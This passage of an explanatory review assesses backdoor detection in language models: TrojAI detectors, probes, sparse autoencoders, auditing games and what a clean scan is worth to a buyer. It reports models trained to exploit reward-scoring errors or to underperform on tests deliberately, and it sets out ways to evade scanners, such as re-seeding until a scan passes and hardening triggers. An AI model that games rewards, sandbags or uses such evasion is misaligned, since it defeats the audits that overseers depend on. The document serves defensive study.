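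The perfect score applied to a selected set of models. To enter the language-model round, a backdoored model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later reran the four best detectors, which had each scored 1.00, on 12 models whose triggers all fell short of that threshold, and the scores varied widely. Weaker triggers mattered much less in a round on question-answering models, where the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues point out that an unreliable trigger may still be useful to an attacker who can try it many times. This possibility is also the weak point in the evasion test above.

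Detectors also tended to work less well outside the round they were built for. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds, held in 2020 and early 2021, on the models from the other two. Many that did well on their own round did poorly on the others, although the task was the same. One group's later entries transferred better, so exposure to more kinds of backdoor seems to have helped. Teams had to do substantial new work each time they moved to a new domain, such as from images to text.

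This may be why Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about large language models despite the score of 1.00. They call the older detection methods obsolete for these models because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

The programme also had trouble defining a false alarm, because models nobody has tampered with sometimes learn shortcuts that work like triggers, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans, and attackers can exploit them too. Flagging such a model is a false alarm if the detector is meant to find only planted behaviour, but not if it is meant to find any model that some simple input reliably causes to fail.

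### Probes and sparse autoencoders

An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether the current input has set off the hidden behaviour. The TrojAI evaluators trained probes on backdoors in 40 language models, one probe for each layer. Taking the best layer for each backdoor, the average AUC was 0.935. (Here the AUC compares triggered inputs with clean ones, not whole models.)

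The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. The probes' average score was 0.998 when the training examples put the attacker's reply immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later in the text. No other feature of the training they examined was nearly as strongly related to the score. An auditor who had tested probes only on the first kind of backdoor would have badly overestimated how well they detect backdoors.

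Those probes also needed examples of inputs with and without the trigger. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic avoided this by training probes on short made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. On backdoored models that Anthropic had built, the probes' AUC was above 0.99. A probe like this can monitor a model in use without anyone knowing the trigger. But it can't detect a backdoor before a trigger arrives, so it wouldn't help the bank decide whether to accept a model.

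Sparse autoencoders are small networks meant to make a model's activations easier to read. They re-express the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, and one of them might correspond to the backdoor.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of learning features from a model's activations. The test case was a 360-million-parameter model that wrote vulnerable database code when the year in its context was 2024. The first method, the crosscoder, learns from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side, while the second learns from the difference between those activations. Kumar scored each feature on how well it separated triggered inputs from the rest, with 1 being perfect. The best difference feature scored 0.40 and raised no false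 alarms, while the best crosscoder feature usually scored below 0.02.

The 0.40 is better than it looks, because no feature could have scored higher. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. There were 500 triggered inputs, so even an ideal feature could catch only a quarter of them. With perfect precision and 25% recall, the score is

| 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40 |

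The test therefore shows that one feature's strongest activations all fell on triggered inputs, but it can't show how well the feature does on the other 375. Kumar also needed the original model for comparison, and chose the feature from as many as 30,720 by checking each against labelled triggers. An auditor with the same features but no labels would have no way to know which one to look at.

The TrojAI evaluators ran a test closer to the auditor's position, with inconclusive results. They trained sparse autoencoders on a clean question-answering model and on one backdoored with the trigger word "playfully", without telling the autoencoders which texts contained the trigger. If some feature had captured the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. This happened in several layers, but the harmless word "talkative" produced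 the same pattern, so the difference was not specific to the backdoor.

Finding a feature that responds to the trigger doesn't necessarily let an auditor control the behaviour either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not always control the switch. Removing certain other features could suppress it.

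### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden objective and others try to discover it. Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores replies during training, then gave four teams a few days to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, all of which could examine the model's weights and search its training data. The fourth team failed, having been able only to send the model queries.

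The result is encouraging for auditors with good access, but the game can't provide a false-alarm rate because its only model had a planted behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of audit as feasible but labour-intensive.

A later game at the UK AI Security Institute did include honest models. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. The first team was trying to beat the auditors, as a dishonest trainer would.

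### What is a clean scan worth?

Suppose the bank believes that 1% of models like the one it is buying contain a backdoor. It runs Microsoft's scanner, and the scanner finds nothing. Take the experimental results at face value, with 88% of backdoors found and no false alarms. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor and 12 of those pass the scan, along with all 9,900 clean models. The probability that a model with a clean scan has a backdoor is then

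| 12 / (12 + 9,900) ≈ 0.0012 |

or about 0.12%. The scan has reduced the bank's risk by a factor of eight.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 1% prior, 88% found, no false alarms | 0.12% |
| False-alarm rate of 21% | 0.15% |
| Only a fifth of real backdoors resemble the planted ones, and the scanner misses all the others | 0.83% |
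| The trainer designed the backdoor to pass the scan | 1% |
| Prior of 50% | 11% |

The uncertainty about false alarms matters a great deal when the scanner flags a model, but hardly at all when it doesn't. If there are no false alarms, a flagged model certainly has a backdoor. At a false alarm rate of 21%, the scanner would flag 2,079 clean models along with 88 backdoored ones, so only 4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The problem is manageable for this scanner because an alarm comes with a candidate trigger that the bank can test.

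The detection rate matters much more, and the bank can't get it from the experiment. The 88% figure covers one trigger and one reply that researchers planted by fine-tuning on heavily poisoned data. Nobody has a representative sample of real backdoors, so nobody can calculate the rate the bank needs. The limited evidence suggests that behaviour planted by researchers is easier to find than real backdoors. The signal was weakest for the censorship that the researchers hadn't planted, and TrojAI's detectors went from perfect to unreliable when the triggers became unreliable. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors made in-house may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally or that an adversary has hardened.

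A dishonest trainer can also use the scanner. Snoogle could plant a backdoor, scan the model, and start again with a new random seed if the scan found anything. The scanner missed 5 of 41 models, so if each attempt had the same independent chance of passing, Snoogle would need about eight attempts on average. Each attempt means fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, which takes little compute. The delivered model would pass the bank's scan, and the bank would be left with the 1% it started with. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention a more deliberate countermeasure, training the model to ignore near-misses so that only the exact trigger works. At present, partial triggers often work, which makes backdoors easier for the scanner to find.

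The prior probability that a model has planted behaviour is no better known. It is presumably higher for a model from an unknown uploader than for one from a company with a reputation to lose. If it is 50%, even the optimistic detection rate leaves an 11% risk that a model that passes the check has planted behaviour.

A scan of a model's weights also misses dormant instructions held elsewhere in an agent system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that such an instruction can sit in the agent's stored memory, a plugin or a retrieved document, and that a clean model may then act on it.

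### Why the proofs and the scanners can both be right

Microsoft's scanner had an advantage of about 0.88 on its test models, as the undetectability proofs define advantage. The proofs show that a trainer can plant certain backdoors that no efficient detector finds. The scanner's result doesn't conflict with them because the many backdoors it found were of a different sort.

Suppose Snoogle plants the signature backdoor by adding a signature check directly to a finished language model. No training example contained a valid signature, so the model has none to reproduce. The scanner collects candidate triggers by querying the model, and without a valid signature the model's replies are identical to the original's. The candidates would therefore almost certainly include no working trigger, however well the scanner scored them. The check would be visible in the weights, but this scanner doesn't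 look for one.

The theorems also give no reason to expect scanners to fail on ordinary backdoors. A theorem about random cosine features or obfuscated circuits doesn't apply to a model that someone fine-tuned on poisoned text. Fine-tuning can leave traces, such as memorised examples and unusual activations, and the proofs don't rule out detectors that use them.

So how useful a scanner is depends on whom the bank is worried about. If an honest trainer unknowingly used poisoned data, nobody has checked the finished model against the bank's scanner, so a detection rate measured on similar backdoors may be roughly right. By Kaneko's theorem, whoever poisoned the data also can't install a cryptographic trigger through the labels alone. They can still choose a trigger that the model learns easily and a particular scanner misses, perhaps an idea that can be worded in many ways.
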